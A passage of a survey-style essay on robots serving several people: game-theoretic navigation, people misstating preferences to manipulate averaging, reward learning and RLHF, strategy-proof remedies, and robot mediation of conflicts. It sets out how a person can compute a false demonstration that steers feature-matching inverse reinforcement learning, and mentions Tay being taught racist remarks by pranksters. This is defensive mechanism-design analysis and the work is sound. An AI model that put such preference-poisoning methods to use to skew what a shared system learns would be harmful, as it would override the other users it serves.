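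This advantage depends on the robot learning Ana's intent in time. Peters and colleagues assume that all uncertainty disappears at the branching time and that the person acts rationally on a definite intent. If Ana stops in front of the door to read a message, neither assumption holds. The robot can update its estimate of the branching time whenever it replans, but it must also keep enough distance to stop.

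When several people are present, their intents usually become clear at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the plan branch at a separate time for each person. In 100 simulated encounters among three agents, the method succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 66% for a single branching time. Average planning time per step also fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds, even though extra branches make the problem larger. The method solves the game for each combination of intents in parallel, then repeatedly adjusts the plans until they match on the stretches they share.

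The number of combinations still multiplies with each extra person, as it does when a robot infers goals. The method also assumes that the robot knows the order in which people will reveal their intents. In *Planning with Approximate Preferences and its Application to Disambiguating Human Intentions*, Neuman and Likhachev (2013) reduce the work by having the robot find out a person's intent only when its plan depends on it. They report that this scales well with the number of people, and ran it on two physical robots.

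The robot's first moves can also change what people intend. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* applies this idea to a robot car at a simulated junction, where whoever reaches the entrance first has the right of way. The car predicts that the other driver may switch from going ahead to yielding, and plans its approach to bring about that switch.

### Do people play equilibria?

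An equilibrium planner typically assumes that people work out a solution to the same game and stick to it. But people in a corridor have perhaps a second to decide and may not have noticed the robot. Two people trying to pass each other sometimes step to the same side. Sarkar and colleagues point out that no single kind of equilibrium describes human reasoning in every situation. *Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics* (2026) models a crowd in which people anticipate one another's movements, and their paths form a Nash equilibrium only in a limiting case.

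Defenders can reply that the robot relies on each solution only briefly before replanning. In Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' test with two people, one of them made an unexpected sharp turn, and the robot adjusted its path the next time it replanned. Replanning works as long as a wrong prediction leaves enough room to react, but it doesn't help a car that has already pulled out in front of a driver who fails to brake.

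Another reply is that an equilibrium can include uncertainty about what people will do. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) argues that planners should predict a probability for each action a person might take, because expecting one action from each person makes the robot too assertive. It also proves that its algorithm finds the global equilibrium of a game suited to crowd navigation.

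But an equilibrium of this kind isn't always a good plan. The doorway game has one in which the robot goes 37% of the time and Ana goes 45% of the time, so they block each other about 17% of the time. On average, the robot loses 4.5 seconds and Ana loses 3.7, which is worse for each of them than either of the other two equilibria. The robot should allow for Ana's uncertainty without adding to it by choosing at random.

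The best defence of modelling the interaction as a game is that the model can be useful without describing people exactly, if it predicts their reactions better than a planner that ignores those reactions. Experiments with people are needed to show whether it does.

### Cooperative, simple and learned predictions

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested several ways of predicting people's movements with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the work tables. The robot used the same planner in every condition. In three of them, it assumed that people would stand still, keep their current speed and direction, or cooperate with it to avoid collisions. In a fourth, it used a neural network trained on recordings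 of pedestrians, and in the last, it ignored people. The table gives the average distance in metres between people's predicted and actual positions.

| Prediction | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Constant speed and direction | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Neural network | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| Cooperation | 1.51 | 0.95 |

The simple assumption of constant speed and direction was the most accurate at both sites, but accuracy didn't make the team more productive. The team was more productive with the robot that ignored people than with the robots that used the neural network or the cooperative model, because it never slowed down for anyone. People also moved most smoothly around it, and some found it more predictable, but they felt less comfortable with it than with the neural network robot. The cooperative model caused more discomfort than either of the two simple assumptions.

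The cooperative model probably did poorly partly because people cooperated less than it predicted. Stratton and colleagues measured how much each side changed course to avoid a future collision. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.183 and people 0.024. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.032 and people −0.041, so on average people there moved towards a collision with the robot. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot in Michigan was easier to ignore. A social value orientation measured between human drivers may therefore not predict how the same people treat a robot. If Ana is unlikely to yield to robots, the robot at the doorway should often wait, even when going first would take less time overall.

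These results come from a slow robot in a very small space. The cooperative model updated the robot's plan only 8 times a second, compared with 20 for the neural network and 50 for the simpler methods. The neural network had no training in this kind of workspace. These results do not directly test the game solvers described above. Lechardoy and colleagues compared their contingency game with an earlier game, not with a learned planner. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) proposes a learned policy as an answer to freezing, but Stratton and colleagues tested learning only for predicting people. It is therefore unclear whether a game-based planner would do better among real people than a robot that has learned its whole policy.

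## Dealing with people who misstate what they want

Suppose the household's robot also runs the thermostat. It watches each person set a temperature and then holds the average. Ana wants 19 degrees, Chen wants 21 and Ben wants 23, so if everyone sets the temperature they want, the robot holds 21. If Ben sets 29 instead, the average is (19 + 21 + 29) / 3 = 23, which is what he wants. A robot that holds the median, the middle of the three values, stays at 21 either way.

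Ana and Chen can also misstate what they want. If the thermostat runs from 15 to 29 degrees, Ana shows 15, Ben shows 29, and Chen has to show 19 to keep the room at 21. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own setting. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) explain in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* that when people with different wishes average a single quantity, there is only one equilibrium, in which everyone except at most one person reports an extreme. The room is as warm as it would have been with honest settings, but the robot has learned something false about all three people and will set the thermostat to 15 when Ana is home alone.

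The welfare rules for the free hour have the same weakness. Under the sum rule the robot vacuums, because vacuuming totals 19 and cooking 18, but Chen can get it to cook by claiming that cooking is worth 10 instead of 8. Under the Nash product the robot cooks, but Ben can get it to fold laundry, which he prefers, by claiming that cooking is worth 2 to him instead of 3. Under the worst-off rule it folds laundry, but Chen can get it to cook by claiming that laundry is worth only 2.

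When a robot pools people's comparisons, one false answer can change what it does. The pooled model made the robot cook when watering the plants was on the list. If Ana falsely claims that she would rather have the plants watered than a meal cooked, cooking's Borda count falls from 0.75 to 0.67, below vacuuming's 0.71, and the robot vacuums instead. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) assumes that people who give feedback answer strategically once they understand the rule, and suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate.

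### When the median is strategy-proof

With Ana at 19 and Chen at 21, Ben can only move the median between 19 and 21. If he shows anything above 21, he gets 21. If he shows something between 19 and 21, he gets that, and if he shows anything below 19, he gets 19. He wants 23, so the best he can get is 21, and he gets it by being honest. In the same way, honesty gives each person the point closest to their favourite within the range that the others leave open.

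This argument assumes that each person has one best temperature and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is strategy-proof when everyone has them. Ben's preferences would break this assumption if he liked 23 best but preferred 19 to 21, because at 19 he wears a jumper and at 21 he is too warm with it and too cold without it. He could then show 19 and move the median to 19, which he prefers to the 21 he would get by being honest.

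Many robot tasks have several good solutions, like the paths to the left and right of a box, with bad ones in between. They also involve several quantities at once, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a plan that is impossible to carry out. Suppose Ana wants the robot to spend half of its free hour vacuuming and half cooking, Ben wants half vacuuming and half laundry, and Chen wants half cooking and half laundry. The median for each chore is 30 minutes, so the three medians add up to an hour and a half, which is more than the hour available.

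The robot could scale the medians to fit the hour, but that lets people manipulate the result again. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, five people divide 100 units of money among three projects. If everyone is honest, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One person would like 20, 20 and 60. If that person proposes 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling them up gives exactly 20, 20 and 60.

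### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no ordinary decision rule can avoid this problem in general. If a rule allows three or more outcomes, doesn't use chance, and always gives everyone a best move, whatever their preferences and whatever the others do, then one person decides alone. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. If such a rule always gives everyone a best move, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either allows only two outcomes or lets one person choose from a fixed menu.

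Fickinger and colleagues apply this to robots that learn from demonstrations. A demonstration works like a vote, because each person picks one of a finite number of ways to act and the learning method turns everyone's picks into the robot's behaviour. Somebody's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others demonstrate, unless the method is a lottery of the kind Gibbard described.

One such lottery is to draw a person at random and do whatever they like best. In the household, the robot would vacuum two thirds of the time and cook one third, for average values of 9 for Ana, 7 for Ben and 2.7 for Chen. The total of 18.7 is slightly below the best possible 19. But suppose each person's favourite chore were worth 10 to them and nothing to the others, and a fourth chore were worth 9.9 to everyone. The lottery would always produce a total of 10, while the fourth chore would produce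 29.7.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that losses of this size are unavoidable in the worst case. They studied systems that learn from several people's comparisons and try to maximise the sum of those people's utilities. With k people, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible sum, however much data it has. The loss can also be small, as the household's free hour shows. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, the usual name for drawing one person to decide, among the strategy-proof ways to combine people's preferences about an AI system.

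Giving up strategy-proofness can also make outcomes worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic person can make one existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad. In a milder example of theirs, adapted here to housework, a robot can either half-clean both Ana's and Ben's rooms, or clean three quarters of Ana's and none of Ben's. Each cares only about their own room. Half-cleaning both has a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for the other plan. But if Ana claims to dislike Ben's room being clean as much as she likes her own being clean, half-cleaning both appears to have a total value of only 0.5. The robot then chooses the other plan, which gives Ana 0.75 instead of 0.5.

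### Computing the best false demonstration

In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot tries to maximise a welfare function of everyone's true rewards, which only the people themselves know, while each person tries to maximise their own. Fickinger and colleagues mainly study a version with two phases, in which the people first demonstrate and the robot then acts on what it has learned. A person's total reward in this version is

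total = β × reward during own demonstration + reward from what the robot does afterwards

Here β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to the person, not how reliably they choose the better action. Gibbard's theorem applies when β is zero or very small. Even if people demonstrate separately, their demonstrations are moves in a game between them, because they all have a stake in how the robot behaves later.

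Fickinger and colleagues show that people can work out how to manipulate feature-matching inverse reinforcement learning, so we can't count on manipulation being too difficult. This method, which Noothigattu and colleagues studied with like-minded teachers, makes the robot's expected features equal the average of the features in everyone's demonstrations.

Ben can therefore use the same calculation as with the thermostat. He works out which features the robot would have if it served only him, and then aims for

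features to demonstrate = N × features Ben wants from the robot − sum of the others' features

where N is the number of people. For the thermostat, this is 3 × 23 − (19 + 21) = 29. In a richer task he may not be able to reach the target exactly, so he looks for the demonstration that comes closest to it, measured by squared distance.

With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are more than 10²⁴ possible demonstrations, too many to check one by one. But Ben can solve for how often to take each action in each state, as in Zhang and Shah's linear programme for fair plans. On a grid of 30 squares, that makes 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 unknown frequencies. Because the features are weighted sums of these frequencies, finding the closest match is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time.

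Fickinger and colleagues tested the attack on a 5 by 6 grid with three features, a horizon of 40 steps and two simulated people. The second person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. This person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person cared only about the first feature, which both valued highly. But when the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, the solver found a dishonest demonstration that worked better for the second person.

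The test shows that the attack is fast, but not that people would use it. The solver knew the other person's demonstration and the robot's method. Without that knowledge, lying can give a worse result than honesty. Suppose Ben wants 23 degrees and shows 29 because he expects Chen to show 21. If Chen shows 25, the average is 24.3, which is further from 23 than the 22.3 Ben would have got by being honest. The solver also matches features instead of directly maximising the person's reward, and the first of the two papers calls its result an approximate best response.

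### Making demonstrations count

Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them. To show the robot 29 degrees, Ben would have to sit in a room at 29 degrees. Suppose each degree away from his favourite causes him one unit of discomfort per hour. An hour at 29 degrees then causes him 6 units. If the robot holds the temperature for 24 hours afterwards, raising it from 21 to 23 spares him 48 units, so he still gains by exaggerating. If the robot holds it for only two hours, he is spared 4 units and does better by being honest. The break-even point is three hours, because each extra degree in his demonstration moves the average by a third of a degree.

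Fickinger and colleagues also give a condition under which every learning method is safe from manipulation:

β > M / γ

M is the most that the robot's action can be worth to anyone, and γ (gamma) is the smallest difference between a person's best option and their next best. A person loses at least β × γ by giving a dishonest demonstration and gains at most M, so above this threshold nobody benefits from dishonesty. If the thermostat has whole-degree settings from 15 to 29, Ana's favourite is worth 10 more to her than the worst setting, and one degree makes a difference of 1. The condition then requires demonstrations to last more than ten times as long as the robot's control. This is far stricter than the one third required in Ben's case, because the condition covers every method and every combination of wishes. The paper defines M and γ for single steps, but for demonstrations with many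 steps the argument seems to require the corresponding values for whole sequences.

People also have less reason to misstate what they want when the final result accounts for less of their utility. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote among three options, with ties broken at random and each person's utilities adding up to 1. A person can gain from a false vote when the other two vote for that person's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would get 0.4 from the false vote, which is more than 1/3. But if people vote by carrying out an option, and the utility of doing so counts as much as that of the final result, the same person gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 from an honest vote and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80 from a false one.

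Without real consequences, a person can gain by misstating what they want whenever their second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. With consequences, twice the second choice's value must also exceed the first choice's value plus 1/3, and both conditions hold for a ninth of all possible utilities. The earlier of the two papers gives 1/9 as the share that stops being manipulable, but this should be 2/9.

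Repeated demonstrations strengthen the effect. Fickinger and colleagues describe a robot that treats the option each person picks most often while operating it as their vote, and then acts once. To change their vote, a person has to pick something other than their favourite in about half of the rounds. If the favourite is worth at most 0.5 and every other option is worth at least 0.1 less, honesty is the best choice when there are more than ten rounds. But if the robot's single decision then applies for 100 rounds, people would need to operate the robot for more than 1,000 rounds first.

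Such a long demonstration phase is a serious burden in itself. It can also harm Ana and Chen, who may be in the room while Ben holds it at 29 degrees. Ben can avoid the heat himself by setting the thermostat to 29 and going out. The remedy is better suited to cases where people demonstrate as part of ordinary life, as when the robot learns from the temperatures they choose for themselves over a whole winter.

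### What honest favourites leave out

Even when the remedy works, a robot that sees only people's favourites may lack the information to identify the best option for the group. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person picks it. A robot that commits to either favourite falls 0.2 short of that total in every round, so its regret, the cumulative shortfall, grows linearly and reaches 20 after 100 rounds.

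To learn more, the robot can carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that they work down their list. An option gets 1 point for each person who picks it first, 1/2 for each who picks it second, and 1/3 for each who picks it third. At the end, the robot chooses among the options with equal probability half of the time and in proportion to their points otherwise. In the household, if doing nothing is excluded as an option, it would vacuum with probability 38%, cook with 33% and fold laundry with 29%.

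The points-based half of this procedure is a lottery of the kind Gibbard's theorem allows. It amounts to drawing a person at random and then picking their first, second or third choice with odds of 6 to 3 to 2, so nobody gains by misreporting their ranking. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the best possible total utility exceeds the procedure's expected total by at most a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. But a household would probably not accept a robot that asks for a full ranking of chores and then picks almost at random.

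### Payments

If people can pay, a robot can choose the plan with the highest total utility without giving anyone a reason to lie about what they want. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others. Suppose the household's utilities are in euros. With all three people, the robot vacuums. Without Ben, it would cook, which is worth €15 to Ana and Chen together, while vacuuming is worth €10 to them, so Ben pays €5. By the same calculation, Ana pays €2. Chen's presence doesn't change the plan, so Chen pays nothing.

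Chen could get the robot to cook by claiming that the meal is worth more than 9. Ana and Ben would then get 10 instead of 19, so Chen would pay €9 for a meal worth only 8. Exaggerating doesn't benefit Chen because the payment depends on what the others lose, not on the value Chen reports.

However, the money can't go to Chen. If Chen received the €7, Chen could get more by claiming that cooking was worth €8.90. The robot would still vacuum, but Ana's and Ben's combined payments would rise to €8.80. To keep everyone honest, the household has to give the money to somebody outside it, such as the robot's manufacturer, and few families would accept that.

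If a robot charged Rosa for bringing her walking frame against her carer's wishes, her freedom to walk would also depend on her savings. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical in real applications, and Fickinger and colleagues leave them out of their model.

Researchers are still developing payment schemes for cases where they are practical. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the mechanism for people who compare options instead of stating exact values. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most payment schemes for training language models cover only one round of questions. People who give feedback repeatedly, as members of a household do every day, have more opportunity to misstate their preferences now to gain influence later.

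### A median of learned preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use payments. The robot estimates each person's reward weights from their comparisons, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. For every feature, it takes the median of the people's weights. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

The method is approximately strategy-proof. The amount a person can gain by misstating their preferences is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every policy that a false answer could lead to, not just the good ones.

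This result does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, because it applies only when the robot can produce any combination of feature values within their ranges. A robot might be able to choose its speed and its distance from people independently, but a robot dividing a free hour between vacuuming and cooking does not meet this condition, because more time on one leaves less for the other.

A median also ignores strong minority preferences, which is another drawback for a household. If avoiding noise has a weight of 0 for Ana, 0 for Ben and 9 for Chen, the average is 3 but the median is 0, so a robot using the median would vacuum outside Chen's door. Under the method's assumptions, the loss from using medians shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so it would be about ten times smaller with 300 people than with three.

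### Do people actually do this?

In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, 120 participants in groups of five voted on how to divide 100 units among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Half of the groups used the average of their votes, and half used the medians, scaled to fit the budget. Under the average, participants largely voted for extremes when they could easily see that this would help them. None of the 288 results under the average matched what honest voting would have produced, compared with 39 of 288 (13.5%) under the median. One dishonest vote can change a result, so these figures understate how many individuals voted honestly.

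Participants voted honestly more often under the median than under the average, but still less often than theory suggested. Many misreported their ideal even when they could not affect the result. Under the scaled median, some could have obtained their ideal by misstating it, but none of them found out how. The median also led to significantly higher total welfare. A robot that uses a median may therefore make good decisions and still be wrong to assume that each person reports what they want.

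A milder change is to discard only the most extreme reports before averaging. In *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023) found in theory and in an experiment that people keep exaggerating unless the rule discards nearly everything, although trimming did make the results more efficient. With three people, discarding the highest and lowest reports leaves only the median.

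Some evidence also suggests that people manipulate less than they could. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found surprisingly low rates of manipulation in elections that used a Borda rule, even among voters who knew they had better information about the others' preferences. The rates rose significantly when voters also knew how the others had actually voted. In a home, people can often see what others show the robot, which is what Ben needs to know for his calculation. The robot could collect everyone's settings privately before revealing any of them.

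People also adapt to algorithms that learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 participants a music player and told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Each participant also read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour on the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar ones.

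These listeners were trying to get the algorithm to serve them better, and they had no conflict with anyone else. This is closer to the teaching in a one-person assistance game than to Ben's 29 degrees. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from Twitter users, is a case with conflicting aims. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to people being able to send extreme inputs without consequences, and argue that it would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

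No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who share a physical robot misstate their wishes to it. The laboratory voters played for assigned stakes, while family members care about each other and can notice when someone exaggerates. If Ben moves the temperature from 21 to 23 by misstating his wish, he gains 2 and Ana and Chen lose 2 each. Concern for them would keep him honest if he gave each of their losses more than half the weight he gives his own gain. Some families probably care that much on most days, but Rosa's carer and her daughter may not care that much about each other.

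Exaggeration can also make up for a flaw in the robot's rule. A robot that pools people's comparisons between options can't measure how badly Chen needs to sleep after a night shift, so Chen may answer every question in whatever way keeps the vacuum cleaner off. If the designer treats those answers as cheating and gives them less weight, the robot will serve Chen even worse. Before penalising someone for misstating their wishes, the designer should check whether honest answers could have shown how much the outcome mattered to them.

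## Settling open conflicts by asking, explaining and mediating

Rosa still wants her walking frame, and Tom still wants the robot to keep it from her until he arrives. Both have stated their wishes accurately, and the robot has understood them. It could apply a welfare rule and act on the result, but when people know they disagree, it can also talk to them.

In *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, Civit, Stower and colleagues list nine things a robot could do when users' preferences conflict. Several involve weighing the users, such as following the expert or alternating between users in proportion to their weights. Others involve the users directly, such as waiting until they agree or discussing the conflict with one or all of them. The table orders the main options roughly by how much the robot intrudes.

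| What the robot does | When it is apt | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds | Little is at stake, the action is easy to undo, or people have already agreed on a rule | The person who loses out feels ignored |
| Asks one person | That person knows a missing fact or has authority over the matter | The others have no say |
| Asks everyone | Several people's answers could change the plan, and there is time | The questions become a nuisance |
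| Proposes a compromise or an order | Some plan is acceptable to all, or the robot can serve people in turn | The robot's first proposal has an advantage |
| Explains a refusal | A safety limit or another person's authority rules out the request | The explanation reveals something private |
| Hands the decision back | The matter is serious and the people can settle it themselves | Waiting favours one side |

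The order is only rough, since refusing to bring Rosa her frame intrudes on her more than asking her a question. Offering to bring the frame when Tom arrives may suit both of them if he is due in 20 minutes, but it amounts to a refusal if he isn't coming until tomorrow. Handing the decision back to Rosa and Tom has a similar problem, because the frame stays out of reach while they talk. Tom gets his way until they agree, so he has no reason to hurry.

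Civit and colleagues also distinguish four levels of explanation. The robot can act without explaining, explain its own decision, mention that another user wants something different, or give that user's reasons. In their example, a nutritionist has told a home robot that its user should consume less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. If the robot refuses, the user may lose trust in it and fetch the soda anyway. If it obeys, it ignores the nutritionist and may harm the user's health. It could instead offer water and explain why, with or without mentioning the nutritionist. It could also tell the nutritionist afterwards that the user took the water but seemed unhappy, which might lead to an agreed number of sodas a week.

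If the robot gives the other person's reasons, the user can dispute them, but the robot also reveals what that person told it. Chen may not want Ben to know why Chen needs the sleep. Civit and colleagues did not test their proposal, and they list its effects on trust and on relations between users as open questions.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A robot can decide whether to ask by comparing two numbers:

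value of asking = expected result if it knows the answer − expected result if it doesn't

The robot should ask a question if the expected gain in utility from knowing the answer is greater than the utility lost by interrupting. In the household example, suppose the robot maximises the sum of utilities, so it plans to vacuum (19) instead of cook (18). There is a 10% chance that Chen missed dinner at work, in which case a meal would be worth 14 to Chen instead of 8, and cooking would total 24. Without asking, the robot should still vacuum, because cooking has an expected total of 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.6. If it knew the answer, it would cook when Chen is hungry and vacuum otherwise, for an expected total of 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 19 = 19.5. The question is therefore worth 19.5 − 19 = 0.5.

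If the penalty for waking Chen is 3, the robot should not wake Chen to ask. If Ana saw Chen come home and knows the answer, and the penalty for asking her is 0.2, the robot should ask Ana.

A question is useful only if an answer could change what the robot does. If Chen had already eaten, the meal would be worth less, but the robot would vacuum either way. A question's value also depends on the welfare rule. A robot that uses the worst-off rule folds laundry, and it has no reason to ask about Chen's dinner, because Ben gets only 3 from cooking whatever the answer.

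This test can undervalue conversation when the robot already knows what everyone wants. People sometimes change their minds or think of a plan that wasn't on the list. Chen might accept vacuuming in the living room if the robot stays out of the corridor. If the robot estimates a 20% chance that a conversation will produce a plan worth 22 instead of 19, the conversation is worth 0.6 even if it reveals nothing about the existing plans. The robot would have to learn such probabilities from earlier conversations, and people who know how it uses their answers may exaggerate.

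### Weighing reasons as well as wishes

A robot that asks people what they want can also ask them why. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a method for choosing between options by weighing people's reasons. The method comes from computational argumentation, which represents a dispute as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another.

The robot first records whether each person wants, rejects or is indifferent to each option, and checks whether these preferences conflict. It then builds the graph. Some arguments come from people, such as "I'm short on time", and others from the robot's observations, such as a patient losing their balance. Each option is also an argument. Every argument has a base score between 0 and 1, and the options start with equal scores. The robot works inwards from the outermost arguments to the options, calculating the strength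 of each:

strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is above zero

strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

Here b is the argument's base score, and E is the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. Support moves an argument's strength towards 1, and attacks move it towards 0. The robot chooses the strongest option. If options tie, it can ask people for more arguments or use another rule, such as picking the more efficient option.

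The paper's example is a robot that tests how frail an older patient is. The carer wants it to repeat any failed test, because the robot sometimes measures badly and patients should get a second chance. The patient does not want repeats, because they are short on time. All three reasons have a base score of 0.5, and each supports one option and attacks the other. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat failed tests.

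The patient then loses their balance during a standing test. This activates and supports the argument that the patient may fall, giving it a strength of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The risk of falling counts against repeating, so E drops to 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests. It can make this change immediately, without retraining.

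This margin is very narrow for a decision about falls. If the carer's belief in second chances had a base score of 0.7, the robot would go back to repeating tests despite the patient's loss of balance. The method treats only an exact tie as unresolved. A designer could have the robot ask whenever the strengths are close, since a small change in one score could then reverse the decision.

When every reason supports one option and attacks the other, the stronger option is the one whose reasons add up to more. People who give more reasons therefore have an advantage, and the designer's graph determines what counts as a separate reason. Suppose the patient had also said, before losing their balance, that they had another appointment soon. In the paper's graph, this supports "I'm short on time" and raises its strength to 0.6, so the carer's reasons still outweigh the patient's by 1.0 to 0.6. If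 the designer had connected the appointment directly to the options, the two sides would have tied at 1.0.

The evaluation involved no trial with users. It calculated the robot's choice for every combination of active arguments, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Carer | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

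These percentages do not show how often a real patient would get their way, because the calculation counts every combination equally. Any one of four warning signs activates the risk of falling, so it is active in 120 of the 128 combinations in the first row. Without the risk-of-falling arguments, the robot repeats and refuses equally often in the first case, and in the second it repeats in 39.2% of combinations and refuses in 49.5%. In a further analysis, the robot repeated less often as the base score of the risk of falling rose, until it refused whenever the risk was present.

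The graph shows which reasons led to the decision, which a single utility number cannot do. When every argument was active in the second case, each direct link to an option changed that option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while links further away changed it by about 0.01 or less. The robot could use these figures to explain its decision, though it does not yet generate explanations.

The people who set up the system decide how much each reason counts. In the example, the researchers collected the arguments in design sessions with health professionals and care recipients, and the two users choose beforehand which ones they agree with. The paper considers giving a carer's health-related reasons higher scores because of the carer's expertise, but warns that this could favour carers and reduce care recipients' autonomy. It also suggests a safeguard against people manipulating the result. For Rosa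 and Tom, a high enough score for Tom's warning would amount to strict priority.

### Robots that step into human arguments

A robot may also try to improve how people treat each other during a disagreement. Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015), in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, studied this with 57 teams (114 participants) working on a problem-solving task. In each team, an actor made a negative remark about either the work or a person. The robot then either tried to repair the damage or did nothing. Each team experienced one of the four combinations of remark and robot response.

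Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the robot's intervention after a personal attack made teams more aware of the conflict, which they otherwise tended to suppress. This awareness may help people deal with an insult that would have kept bothering them, but it may also prolong a quarrel they would soon have forgotten. A household robot should probably be slower to comment on a sharp remark between Ana and Ben than on a dispute over its own next task, which it has to resolve anyway.

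In *"Stop. I See a Conflict Happening."*, Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018) tested a small robot called Keepon as a mediator between young children. It pointed out conflicts as they began and prompted the children to find a solution. Children were more likely to resolve conflicts constructively with this mediation than without it. However, two people controlled everything the robot said and did, according to DigiKey's *Cute Little Robot Helps Children Argue Better*. The experiment therefore shows that children may accept such prompts from a robot, but not that a robot could recognise a conflict by itself. The researchers also think that children from poorer households might need a different kind of interaction because they tend to have less training in resolving conflicts (Labroots, 2018).

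*A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*, by Gillet, van den Bos and Leite, describes a robot that estimated how well children were collaborating and responded to changes as they happened. The study involved 39 children, 13 of whom had arrived in Sweden within the previous two years, and explored whether a robot could help overcome bias between groups. Estimating collaboration is easier than judging whether somebody has a fair complaint, because that often depends on what happened before the robot arrived.

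In all three studies, the conflict or division was between people and did not concern the robot's next action. The studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about Rosa and Tom, who might see the robot as a party to their dispute because it controls the frame.

### Who sets the priorities in language-model systems

Language models can read a wider range of requests and reasons than a fixed graph contains, but somebody still has to decide whose request comes first. In *COMMET*, that person is the user whose task the robot is carrying out. The system handles four kinds of problem that people cause during household tasks:

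- The object or place the robot needs is missing.
- Somebody is using the space or object it needs.
- An object is in the wrong state, such as a closed door or a full container.
- Another person tries to talk to the robot or give it a command.

To detect these problems, the system compares what the robot sees and hears with stored examples. If no example is similar enough, a language model trained on such scenes judges the scene instead. The larger version was right on 87.3% of the test scenes, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4o. On scenes that contained a conflict, accuracy fell to 77.2% and 50.0%. The trained model was just as accurate without the stored examples, so their main benefit was saving about 0.2 seconds per judgement.

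Before using the robot, the user chooses a solution for each of 20 example conflicts and rates how urgent each situation is. When a real conflict occurs, GPT-4o summarises the user's choices in similar cases and selects a solution. If Ana, the user, has sent the robot to the sink and a guest is washing their hands there, the robot can wait, speak to the guest, look for another sink or ask Ana. According to the paper, telling the person to leave is best if the user is in a hurry. The guest's hurry counts only if Ana chooses to consider it. That may be acceptable for a few seconds at a sink, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute between two principals. The preliminary study tested conflict detection and left users' ratings of the chosen solutions to future work.

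*MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) handles several users' rules and schedules. Users first write down their preferences. One language-model agent searches these documents, a second breaks the search into smaller questions and repeats those that get no answer, and a third, called the Planner, writes a plan and settles conflicts. Users can then ask which rules the Planner considered and request changes.

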